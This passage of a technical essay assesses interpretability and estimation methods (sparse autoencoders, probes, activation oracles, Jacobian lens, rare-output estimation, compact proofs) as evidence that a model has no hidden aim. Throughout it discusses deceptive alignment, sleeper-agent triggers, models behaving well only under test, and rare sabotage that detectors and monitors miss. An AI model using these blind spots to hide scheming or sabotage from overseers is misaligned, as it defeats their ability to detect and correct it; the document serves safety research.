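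Those other latents often had less obvious meanings. The most sensitive one for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and the researchers couldn't interpret the best one for transit infrastructure. The best result was a latent for the history of tourist attractions, which fired on every snippet rated at least 9 but missed some with lower ratings. An auditor who searched the labels for "brain" would probably have chosen a worse detector than the best one in the dictionary.

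A latent may sometimes fail to fire on a concept because its label is too broad, and it reliably detects something narrower. The researchers also found groups of latents that each seemed to cover part of a topic. For example, one fired near the word "brain", often where the highlighted latent did not. A team could therefore count a concept as present whenever any latent in a group fires. If ten latents were each 40% sensitive and 99% specific, with independent errors, the group would be 99.4% sensitive and 90.4% specific. However, real latents in a group probably miss many of the same instances, and the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept using interpretable latents.

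These were preliminary results on an old model, but the concepts were common and easy to recognise. About 20 million tokens of text contained too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to run the test. A developer would have the same difficulty with a concept such as concealing sabotage from an evaluator, and would probably have to write the examples itself.

### Probes and dictionaries compared on harmful intent

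In the Google DeepMind project, Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether latents make better detectors than ordinary probes. They tested this on recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. They expected a probe restricted to a few latents to pick up the real concept. An ordinary probe can use every coordinate of the activation, so they expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training data as well. If so, the latents would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

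The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some dangerous-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words a text contained. The off-distribution test used different collections, two jailbreaks absent from training, and new harmless instructions such as repeating a text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 off-distribution ones. All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

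The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training set. A probe using about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

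Some of the relevant information was missing from the dictionary. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A developer that checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction lost almost no information about harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simpler concepts, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. Latents may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case using fewer latents doesn't protect against the accidental patterns. The comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probe, because the researchers trained it on data they had cleaned using latents. The result also comes from only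 one task in one model.

Parallel studies mostly reached the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. On three tasks where SAE probes did poorly on unfamiliar data, removing latents that seemed to track accidental patterns recovered only a small part of the lost performance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well SAE latents and linear probes detect whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Results on other datasets varied widely, and both methods did badly on one of them, so linear probes don't always generalise as well as they did for harmful intent.

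However, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that latents related to refusal improved detection of adversarial prompts unlike those in training. They had selected these latents for their causal effect on refusal, which may have filtered out many accidental patterns.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, defend the idea of decomposing activations but blame current dictionaries. They point out that a concept can be stored as a direction without any linear probe being able to read it reliably, because other concepts interfere. Suppose a model has d_z = 1,000,000 concepts, of which k = 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the number of dimensions needed to recover them is about

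nonlinear methods: k·ln(d_z/k) ≈ 920

linear methods: (k²/ln k)·ln(d_z/k) ≈ 20,000

An activation with 4,096 coordinates is large enough for the first but not for the second. A linear probe may still work on familiar data by relying on which concepts usually appear together, but fail on a new combination.

In their simulations, a slower method that solves for the active concepts separately on each input recovered them almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary. With the dictionary an SAE had learned, it did not close the gap, because many of the learned directions were wrong. On real activations, their method beat ordinary probes on Pythia-70m and top-k SAEs on all eight datasets tried with Gemma-2-2B. These results are promising, but the advantage they report over ordinary probes is for a very small model.

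A developer that can name a concept and has varied examples of it should therefore probably start with a linear probe, and test it on combinations absent from training. A probe still provides evidence from inside the model, so the SAE's worse performance is not a reason to rely on behaviour alone. These results were one reason the Google DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's wider move towards tasks on which researchers can check whether a method works. But such tasks test concepts that somebody has already named, so they measure how well detectors for those concepts work without showing which concepts have been missed.

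### Whether deception is one concept

Training a probe for "deception" requires examples, so researchers must decide what counts as deception. Saying that a system deceives is a claim about what it believes, what it wants and what it expects others to believe, and many different computations could fit that description. Earlier work cited by Yeo and colleagues found a single direction that captures refusal in chat models. That is an encouraging precedent, but refusing is a fairly uniform act, whereas deceiving a user about a fact and hiding a flaw in a program may have little in common inside the network.

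One reply is that a detector of intentional falsehood would be enough. If a model represents "the model believes X" in a simple way, researchers could catch it whenever it believes X and says the opposite. Developers don't want models to lie at all, so they wouldn't need to distinguish strategic deception from other lies. If a detector that could catch every lie found none, they could conclude that the model wasn't deceiving anyone.

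This could work for static facts, such as which country Paris is in. It is much less clear that a model stores a belief like "this safeguard is adequate" or "this program has no security flaws" in a form a probe can read. The detector would also have to identify which belief each sentence in the output depends on. It might extract factual claims from the output and search the activations for matching beliefs, but that is speculative.

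Even a perfect detector of intentional falsehood would cover a different set of cases from the one that matters:

| What the model does | Says something it believes is false? | Deceives the user or developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes dialogue for a liar in a story the user requested | Yes, in character | No |
| Denies having read the grading criteria when it has read them | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves a flaw it has noticed out of a code review | No | Yes |
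| Calls a safeguard adequate because the user wants to hear it, without having formed a view | No | Arguably |
| Gives a wrong answer that it believes | No | No |

The detector would miss the code review, which is probably the most useful of these to a model sabotaging a project. Each lie it caught would still support a presence claim. To support an absence claim, the developer would have to either limit the claim to lies or add detectors for omission and indifference to the truth and test them on labelled cases.

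### A clean result from 1,000 latents

In the hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, the team checks its 1,000 latents after giving the model some safety fine-tuning, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. To support that conclusion, the team also needs the result from before the fine-tuning. If none of the same latents caused deception then either, the search shows no improvement. If several did, the team has evidence that those particular mechanisms have weakened, although the model may now produce deception through other mechanisms.

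Now consider the plain claim that the model doesn't deceive. Let c again be the chance that the search reaches the mechanism, which here means selecting a latent that drives the deception. Suppose the chance of a hidden aim was 10% before the search, and the causal test detects a driving latent 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A random selection of 1,000 of the dictionary's 32,768 latents would include a given one about 3% of the time. If c is 3%, finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden aim to only 9.8%. If better selection raises c to 90%, finding nothing lowers it to 3%. The conclusion therefore depends on how well labels predict which latents cause the deception, which can't be learned from the clean result.

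The team could estimate how well labels identify the relevant latents by testing a behaviour that the model openly displays, such as flattering users. It would measure every latent's causal effect on flattery, then check how many of the latents with the strongest effects it would have picked from their labels. If it would have picked only a third, a clean result for deception deserves much less trust. The estimate might still be too optimistic, since the labels for flattery may be unusually clear.

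Another option is to rank latents by their causal effect on some deceptive outputs and read the labels only afterwards. Barez and colleagues suggest wording such as "no deception circuit was found" among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores. Ranking first prevents a harmless-sounding label from ruling out a latent, but it requires examples of deception, and ranking latents one at a time can still miss redundant ones. Barez and colleagues also warn that a mechanism absent from a simplified copy of a model may still exist in the original. An aim hidden in a dictionary's reconstruction error would be an example.

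### Asking a model to describe activations

Some newer methods produce words directly, so researchers don't have to build a detector for each concept. Anthropic tried a simple version in August 2024, inserting a latent's direction in place of X in the phrase "The meaning of the word X is" and letting the model continue. This worked for simple concepts such as "big". But for a latent that fired on "sheet" in the context of spreadsheets, Claude 3 Sonnet described a thin, flat piece of material such as paper, which is a plausible meaning of "sheet" but not the spreadsheet one.

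An activation oracle is a language model, usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study, trained to answer questions about activations. It receives the activations at reserved places in its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on varied tasks and report in *Activation Oracles* that they matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. However, Barez and colleagues cite a later study in which oracles gave no clear advantage to AI agents that audit other models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

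An oracle can also fail to report something that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "moon", while giving hints about it or refusing to reveal it. They then trained oracles on activations from different versions and asked each oracle to name the secret word. These are the results for models trained only on the hinting task:

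| Oracle's training activations | Secret word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| From the original model, which has no secret word | 94% |
| From a model with a different secret word | 71% |
| From a model with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the same secret did worst, although one would expect it to do best. A linear probe could still read the word from that oracle's own activations, so the information was there but the oracle didn't report it. On models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. The experiments used one small model and five words, but they give developers reason for caution about training an oracle on their own model's activations, because an aim that is always active resembles a secret word that is always present.

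Natural language autoencoders check each description by having a second model rebuild the activation from it. But if the score is based on squared error, a description can leave out a small component of the activation and still score almost as well, just as an SAE can.

Oracles don't entirely remove the need for a list of concepts either. Bersia and Gaintseva asked for a secret word because they knew there was one. If an auditor asks whether the model is lying, the answer may be a correct "no" even though the model is leaving something out.

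### Words the model is disposed to say

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs neither a question nor labelled examples. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation h at token t changes the final layer at that token and every later one. They averaged these effects over a thousand ordinary prompts:

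J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the matrix that turns its final vector into token scores. The averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves a general tendency to say a word, even if the model never says it in this text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five under instructions to "introspect deeply", the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "consciousness", although the output contained only the count.

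The researchers tested whether the model uses the representations the lens shows by altering them. When they suppressed the J-space, which consists of activations that are combinations of a few lens directions, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. During some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise would not have. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. These experiments are good evidence that the words can reflect something the model uses.

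Some important parts of the model's computation may not appear as words. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "sandbagging an evaluation" could appear only as fragments or related words, although extensions can handle some phrases. The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next word of the output. The suppression experiment also shows that the model can do a lot without the J-space, so a habit of writing slightly worse code for certain users might run automatically, as grammar does, without appearing there.

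Someone also has to read the output. Even after skipping the first 20 layers of the 60-layer model and keeping only the ten highest-scoring words per token at each remaining layer, a task of 100,000 tokens produces 40 million words. A team that filters these for "trick" and "secretly" is again relying on a list of concepts. It could instead rank words by how much more common they became after a stage of training and read those at the top, which can reveal concepts nobody thought to list. However, a word that appears in only one transcript in a million would still rank near the bottom.

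## Average scores and rare dangerous behaviour

Any score that averages over ordinary text gives very little weight to rare events. Suppose a sabotage mechanism is active on one token in 100,000. When active, it adds a squared length of 50 to activations whose total variance is 100, and a reconstruction that omits it costs the model 5 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and losing 5 nats means giving the correct token about 148 times less probability.) Averaged over all tokens, omitting the mechanism costs

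(50 / 100,000) / 100 = 0.0005% of the variance

5 / 100,000 = 0.00005 nats of loss

If a dictionary raises the loss by 0.2 nats, as in the earlier splicing example, its other errors add 4,000 times as much loss as omitting the mechanism does. If zeroing the layer raises the loss from 2 to 10, a reconstruction whose only fault is this omission still recovers 99.9994% of the loss. Testing on more text makes these averages more precise but doesn't change the mechanism's share of them.

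Researchers could look instead at the tokens with the largest errors. In a test of a million tokens, the mechanism would be active about ten times. If the dictionary otherwise leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, the squared error on those ten tokens is about 51 instead of 1, so they stand out. But the best Llama dictionary described earlier leaves 28% unexplained. At that level, the error would be about 78 instead of 28, and many harmless tokens probably have errors that large. Worst-case scores therefore become useful only once the average is very good.

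### Rare, absent and deliberately triggered

The remedy depends on whether the rare mechanism appears a few times in the test data, doesn't appear there at all, or is one that somebody knows how to trigger.

| The mechanism | Dictionary | Probe | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears a few times in the test data | May lack a latent for it, with almost no effect on the average error | Can detect it if someone finds and labels examples, but false alarms may outnumber real detections | Can omit it with almost no loss of average faithfulness |
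| Never appears in the test data | Has test scores that carry no information about it | Has unknown sensitivity to it | Omits its connections, because none of them is active |
| Responds to a deliberate trigger | May have latents for the resulting behaviour, which fire only once the trigger is present | May miss it if an attacker can keep trying new wordings | Can be accurate on ordinary prompts and wrong on triggered ones |

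When the mechanism does appear in the test data, more text and more careful searching make it easier to find. False alarms are the main difficulty for a probe. If a probe fires on 0.1% of harmless tokens and the mechanism is active on one token in 100,000, the probe produces about 100 false alarms for every real detection. An auditor could still read the flagged passages, which is much less work than reading everything.

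Testing a model on more text of the same kind doesn't help if the dangerous mechanism is never active on that text. A developer that tests only short chats could add millions more and learn nothing about a mechanism that depends on a tool's output after hours of work. To detect that mechanism, the developer would need a different kind of test, such as long tasks that use tools.

When a behaviour has a deliberate trigger, its frequency in the test data does not predict its frequency in use. If a trigger consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, five random tokens match it about once in 2.6 × 10²³ attempts, but a person who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also discusses deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well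 only there. Such a model would avoid the dangerous behaviour when it detected a test, but could show it often in ordinary use. A model could also learn to represent its aim in ways that the developer's detectors miss, so that its failures are least visible where the developer looks.

### Reconstruction and detection on unfamiliar data

The tools can also be less accurate on unfamiliar data. In the Google DeepMind project on harmful intent, training a probe on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered its score 24 times as much on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. Ordinary probes can get worse too, as they did in the tests of whether a question is answerable.

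What a dictionary captures also depends on how closely its training text matches the test text, as the medical dictionaries and the missing refusal latents showed. Those were fairly mild changes of subject or format, and even the unfamiliar prompts in the harmful-intent project were short requests to a chatbot. A small drop on one new dataset therefore doesn't limit how large the drop could be in an untested situation.

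A developer can measure reconstruction error on live inputs without labels, so it could treat an unusually large error as a warning that the dictionary doesn't capture what the model is doing on that input. This would catch some strange inputs, but probably not the sleeper agents' trigger, because a prompt that mentions 2024 looks much like one that mentions 2023.

### How much a clean test rules out

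Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit is about 0.3%. If people use the model 10 million times, the test is compatible with up to 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials.

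The true rate may well be zero. The limit states only what the trials rule out, and it relies on assumptions that real tests often violate:

- The trials have to be independent. If the developer makes 1,000 prompts by lightly rewording ten originals, it may effectively have only ten trials, and the limit rises to about 26%.
- Somebody has to notice each failure. If the grader catches only 40% of failures, the limit after 1,000 trials is about 0.75%, or 75,000 failures in 10 million uses.
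- The trials have to resemble real use. The limit therefore doesn't apply to a deliberate trigger, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The same limit applies to internal evidence. If a deception probe doesn't fire on any of 1,000 transcripts, this shows at most that it would fire on fewer than about 0.3% of similar transcripts. Examining a model's internals can improve on sampling only if it provides information about inputs that nobody has run.

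### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, tried to estimate probabilities too small for sampling to measure. An event much rarer than 1/n will almost never appear in n samples, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

They used transformers with one, two and four layers and activations of 512 numbers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or Spanish words. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens that the model ranked first with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They knew these probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

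One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the target output more likely than under the original distribution p, then corrects for the change:

probability of the output = average over inputs x from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the output occurs, otherwise 0]

If an input is 10,000 times as likely under q as under p, each hit on it counts as 1/10,000. Wu and Hilton chose q by using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. Treating each token separately worked better on the smaller models, while changing one token at a time and accounting for interactions between tokens worked better on the larger ones.

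The other approach uses the model's last activations before it scores the possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, then combined every a with every b. This turns n activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remain interested in using activations because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the dangerous output, which may be practically impossible. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the hashes as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

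A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is hard for both approaches. The search may never find the phrase. If none of the 65,536 inputs contains it, none of the activations shows its effect, and recombining them would probably not recreate that effect.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another activation method on the same models. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

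1. Fit a distribution to the model's last activations and draw a set of points from it.
2. Score each point by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
3. Discard the points with the lowest scores and copy the others.
4. Move the copies around at random, guided by the fitted distribution, without letting any score fall below the current threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins.

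The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each round. If a tenth survive each round, the estimate after nine rounds is 10⁻⁹.

In these tests, the input searches often returned zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities, and use a score that handles zeros directly.

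Recombining activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but its errors varied more between targets. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better. The heavier penalty is normally more appropriate for a safety case, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But a method that overestimates on small models may not do so on a large one.

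All these experiments concern a single output token after a string of unrelated tokens. A company worried about one token could block it, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge, whereas sabotage would involve long outputs and actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu add that their method can find activations that no real text produces, and that nobody has tested it at modern scale. They treat the estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a guarantee.

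Such estimates would also be hard to check on a frontier model. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a relative error of about 48% in the measured rate. Nobody could run billions of long agent tasks to find the true rate.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to apply the idea to deceptive alignment. A developer would build a distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to everything the model might encounter in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't take such an action by accident. The developer would be estimating over all possible tests instead of searching for the right one, but the probabilities could be far below 10⁻⁹.

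### Estimates without running the model

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to calculate a network's average behaviour directly from its weights. In 2025 it shifted towards the concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, as it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

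Their method tracks how the whole distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. It describes the distribution by its means and covariances, then adds higher-order cumulants, which measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian. At each layer, the researchers calculate how the weights and the nonlinear function change these numbers, without running any inputs through the network.

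For a network of width n and a target error ε, the computing time grows as follows when depth is fixed and the target error is small enough:

sampling: n²/ε²

best version of the method: n/ε²

At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value inside a four-layer network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than sampling could usefully measure with that compute, their method's relative error was still under 30%. Unlike the activation methods, it doesn't need a sample that comes close to the rare event.

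The networks in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* were untrained, so they contained no aims or backdoors. The organisation compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the method would have to track them. The organisation proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which patterns matter and updating that advice at every training step. If this is necessary, an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights couldn't produce the estimate.

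The calculation also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the text and tool outputs that an agent will encounter.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's long-term plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan calls for an adversarially robust estimator, because training a model to lower an estimate can also teach it behaviour that the estimator misses.

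### Proofs that cover every input

Unlike an estimate, a proof can guarantee a minimum level of performance over all inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether understanding a model makes such a proof shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all.

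The models attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one just below it, then copy what they attend to. The researchers used this explanation to avoid checking every input. For example, they showed that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on all the others, so only the simpler sequences need to be checked.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
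|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the attention and copying steps, then check simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation, in the best of the shortest proofs | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because the proof assumes that whatever the explanation omits takes the worst possible values. A small omission can therefore lower the guarantee a lot, even if it would have little effect on an average score. In one kind of proof, a simple approximation for part of the model reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost zero, and a better bound on the same part raised it to 63%.

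A compact proof covers every input, so it accounts for behaviour that is absent from the test data. But it can rule out rare behaviour only if the guarantee is very tight. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves room for failures on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. To rule out failures on more than one input in 100,000, the guarantee would have to reach 99.999%. Gross and colleagues' approach also works with other scores, so a proof could in principle target one dangerous output directly, if someone can define that output formally.

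The main obstacle to larger models is the way worst-case errors build up across components. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound for one layer after another:

error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch the difference between two activations. If every K_l is 2 and each layer adds an error of at most 1, the bound on the total error after 60 layers is about 10¹⁸. The actual error may be tiny, because errors in different directions often cancel or shrink, but we can't use this in the proof without explaining why it happens.

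That work tries to construct proofs automatically from a crosscoder, instead of by hand for each model. It uses a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories and a crosscoder with 1,536 latents. The proof treats the latents separately, which creates an error wherever they interact. For example, if two latents contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, applying ReLU to their sum gives 1, but applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 3.

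On average, the strongest latent at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Even so, the method gives useful guarantees only for individual MLP layers, not for the whole model. The work also reports early evidence of significant interactions in sleeper agents, which fits the earlier worry that latents that look harmless could together amount to sabotage.

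Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, which is close to what the Alignment Research Center is attempting. This would stop the errors from growing very large, but the result would no longer be a guarantee. It would be least reliable if the unexplained part of the model contained an organised mechanism, because errors from such a mechanism may not cancel out the way noise does.

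### Whether a dangerous plan could be rare

One reply is that a consequential plan needs sustained reasoning. To sabotage a research project without being caught, a model would have to choose targets, remember what it had told people and adjust when something went wrong. A mechanism doing all this must be active on more than one token in 100,000 of the transcripts in which it operates.

The reply is largely right about a single transcript. Suppose a plan is active on 1,000 tokens of a 100,000-token transcript. A probe that detects the plan on only 5% of those tokens would almost certainly fire at least once if its misses were independent. However, a blind spot such as feature absorption would make them dependent. The plan might also use ordinary features for remembering, coding and predicting people's reactions, which are also active in honest work. An auditor could then see the reasoning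 throughout the transcript and not recognise it as sabotage.

The plan can still be rare across transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 contains it and all transcripts are equally long, it is active on

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 of all tokens

This is the same frequency as in the opening example, so sustained reasoning can have a negligible effect on average scores. A developer would need about 3,000 independent transcripts for a 95% chance that at least one contains the plan. If the plan begins only when the model gains access to a particular system, and no test provides that access, the plan could be absent from any number of transcripts.

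A model can also do some kinds of serious harm with very little reasoning. In a few tokens, it could leak a password, approve one bad change to a program, or leave a warning out of a report. It might do so from a habit acquired in training, without planning it at the time.

Sustained reasoning therefore supports monitoring the model in use more strongly than it supports declaring the model safe before release. Even if no test had included the situation, a monitor would have 1,000 chances to notice the plan in the transcript where it occurs. By then, however, the model would already be carrying it out.

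## Requirements stated as a share of the model explained

Monitoring begins after release, so a developer that wants to rule out a hidden aim in a model before releasing it has to decide how much of the model to explain. Proposals range from every feature to a handful of relevant ones, and the percentages are often shares of different things.

### Enumerating every feature

Elhage and colleagues set out the strictest standard in 2022. They wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and their idea was to list every feature in the model and check each one. If F is the full list, the developer would try to establish something like

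for every feature f in F that represents deception, f takes no part in circuits X, Y and Z

where X, Y and Z are circuits that would put deception into practice. The simpler claim that F contains no feature for deception would usually be false, since a model has to represent bad behaviour in order to represent the world. A complete list of features is therefore only a start. The developer also needs to know which circuits are dangerous and which features take part in them.

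The proposal assumes that the list of features is complete and that someone can tell whether it is. In a network without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, so researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. They have no such list to start from when features are in superposition. They also can't find one feature, remove its direction and then look for the rest, because that direction overlaps with those of other features.

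Elhage and colleagues see three ways to get the full list: train a model without superposition, find the directions afterwards (as SAEs try to), or reduce superposition in training and then find the remaining directions. The first works in toy networks but raises the loss. They expect a large increase in a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because many features are very rare and superposition can store rare features with little added loss. They also reject studying only a narrow set of inputs, because a safety claim needs an account that holds on every input, including unfamiliar ones. The features that occur together on a narrow set may be at right angles, which makes them easy to separate there.

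Suppose enumeration succeeded and produced 12 million features, as many as the live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. At one minute each, checking them would take a person 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. A language model could do it much faster, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless features, people would have to examine about 12,000 of them. If it missed 1% of harmful features, the check would no longer support a claim about every feature. The approach also relies on the strong feature hypothesis, that everything the model represents is a feature a person can judge in isolation.

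### The argument for near-complete explanation

A developer could give up on a full list of features and still face an argument that it must explain almost everything:

1. An absence claim covers every mechanism in the model.
2. The dangerous mechanism could be in the part that nobody has explained.
3. Nothing except an explanation limits what the unexplained part can do.
4. The developer can therefore support the claim only by explaining nearly all of the model.

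Taken strictly, the premises require explaining all of the model, since even the last 0.1% could contain the mechanism. Whether explaining nearly all of it is enough depends on how likely the unexplained part is to contain the mechanism.

The first premise holds for a claim such as "this model has no hidden aim". A developer can avoid it by making a narrower claim, for example that no mechanism of a certain kind affects one specified decision.

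The second premise is true as a statement of what is possible, but the probability varies enormously. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed this with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue that Oliver Habryka moderated. Greenblatt said that the chance of catching scheming depends on how researchers sampled the components they explained, and on what fraction of the components is enough to identify it. Suppose a hidden aim uses ten components and a team explains a random share of the model:

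| Share explained | Chance of missing the aim if any one component reveals it | Chance of missing it if all ten are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | One in 10 billion | 65% |
| 99% | Negligible | 10% |
| 99.9% | Negligible | 1% |

Explaining half the model is plenty if each component reveals the aim, but explaining 99% leaves a substantial risk if each component looks harmless by itself. Real teams don't explain a random share, and the parts they leave until last may be the most tangled. Nanda has guessed that important abilities, including deception, lie in the cleaner part of a model, but he says he isn't sure.

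Shlegeris doubted that there is a single threshold. He suggested asking how strongly a clean result favours safety at each share explained. With c as the chance that the search reaches the aim and s as the detector's sensitivity, and with no false alarms, a clean result is more likely from a safe model by a factor of

1 / (1 − cs)

This factor is 2 when cs is 50%, 10 when it is 90%, and 100 when it is 99%. The share a developer needs depends on the initial chance of a hidden aim and how much risk the developer can accept. Lowering that chance from 10% to 0.1% requires a cs of about 99%, as in the earlier example, but lowering it from 1% to 0.5% requires only about 50%.

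In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt says that even if mechanistic interpretability did well as a field, its evidence would probably not shift his odds against deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold shift would lower a 10% chance of deceptive alignment to about 1.1%. One reason is that a full explanation might be an enormous program whose pieces each make sense locally but interact in unforeseen ways that amount to scheming. So in the formula, s can stay below 1 even when c reaches 1.

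The third premise is the weakest, because an auditor can sometimes limit what a mechanism can do without explaining it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on the dialogue. He recommends looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of the model's behaviour. If 20 numbers at layer 40 determined whether the model approved a change to a program, the first 40 layers could affect that decision only through those numbers. An auditor could focus on them and leave the rest unexplained.

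Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that researchers already look for such small sets, and that a circuit must include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss. He suspects that models really are that messy, whereas Wentworth thinks the methods are primitive. The third premise therefore isn't true in principle, but nobody has yet found sets of variables small enough to replace explanation in a large model.

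### Where the 99% figure comes from

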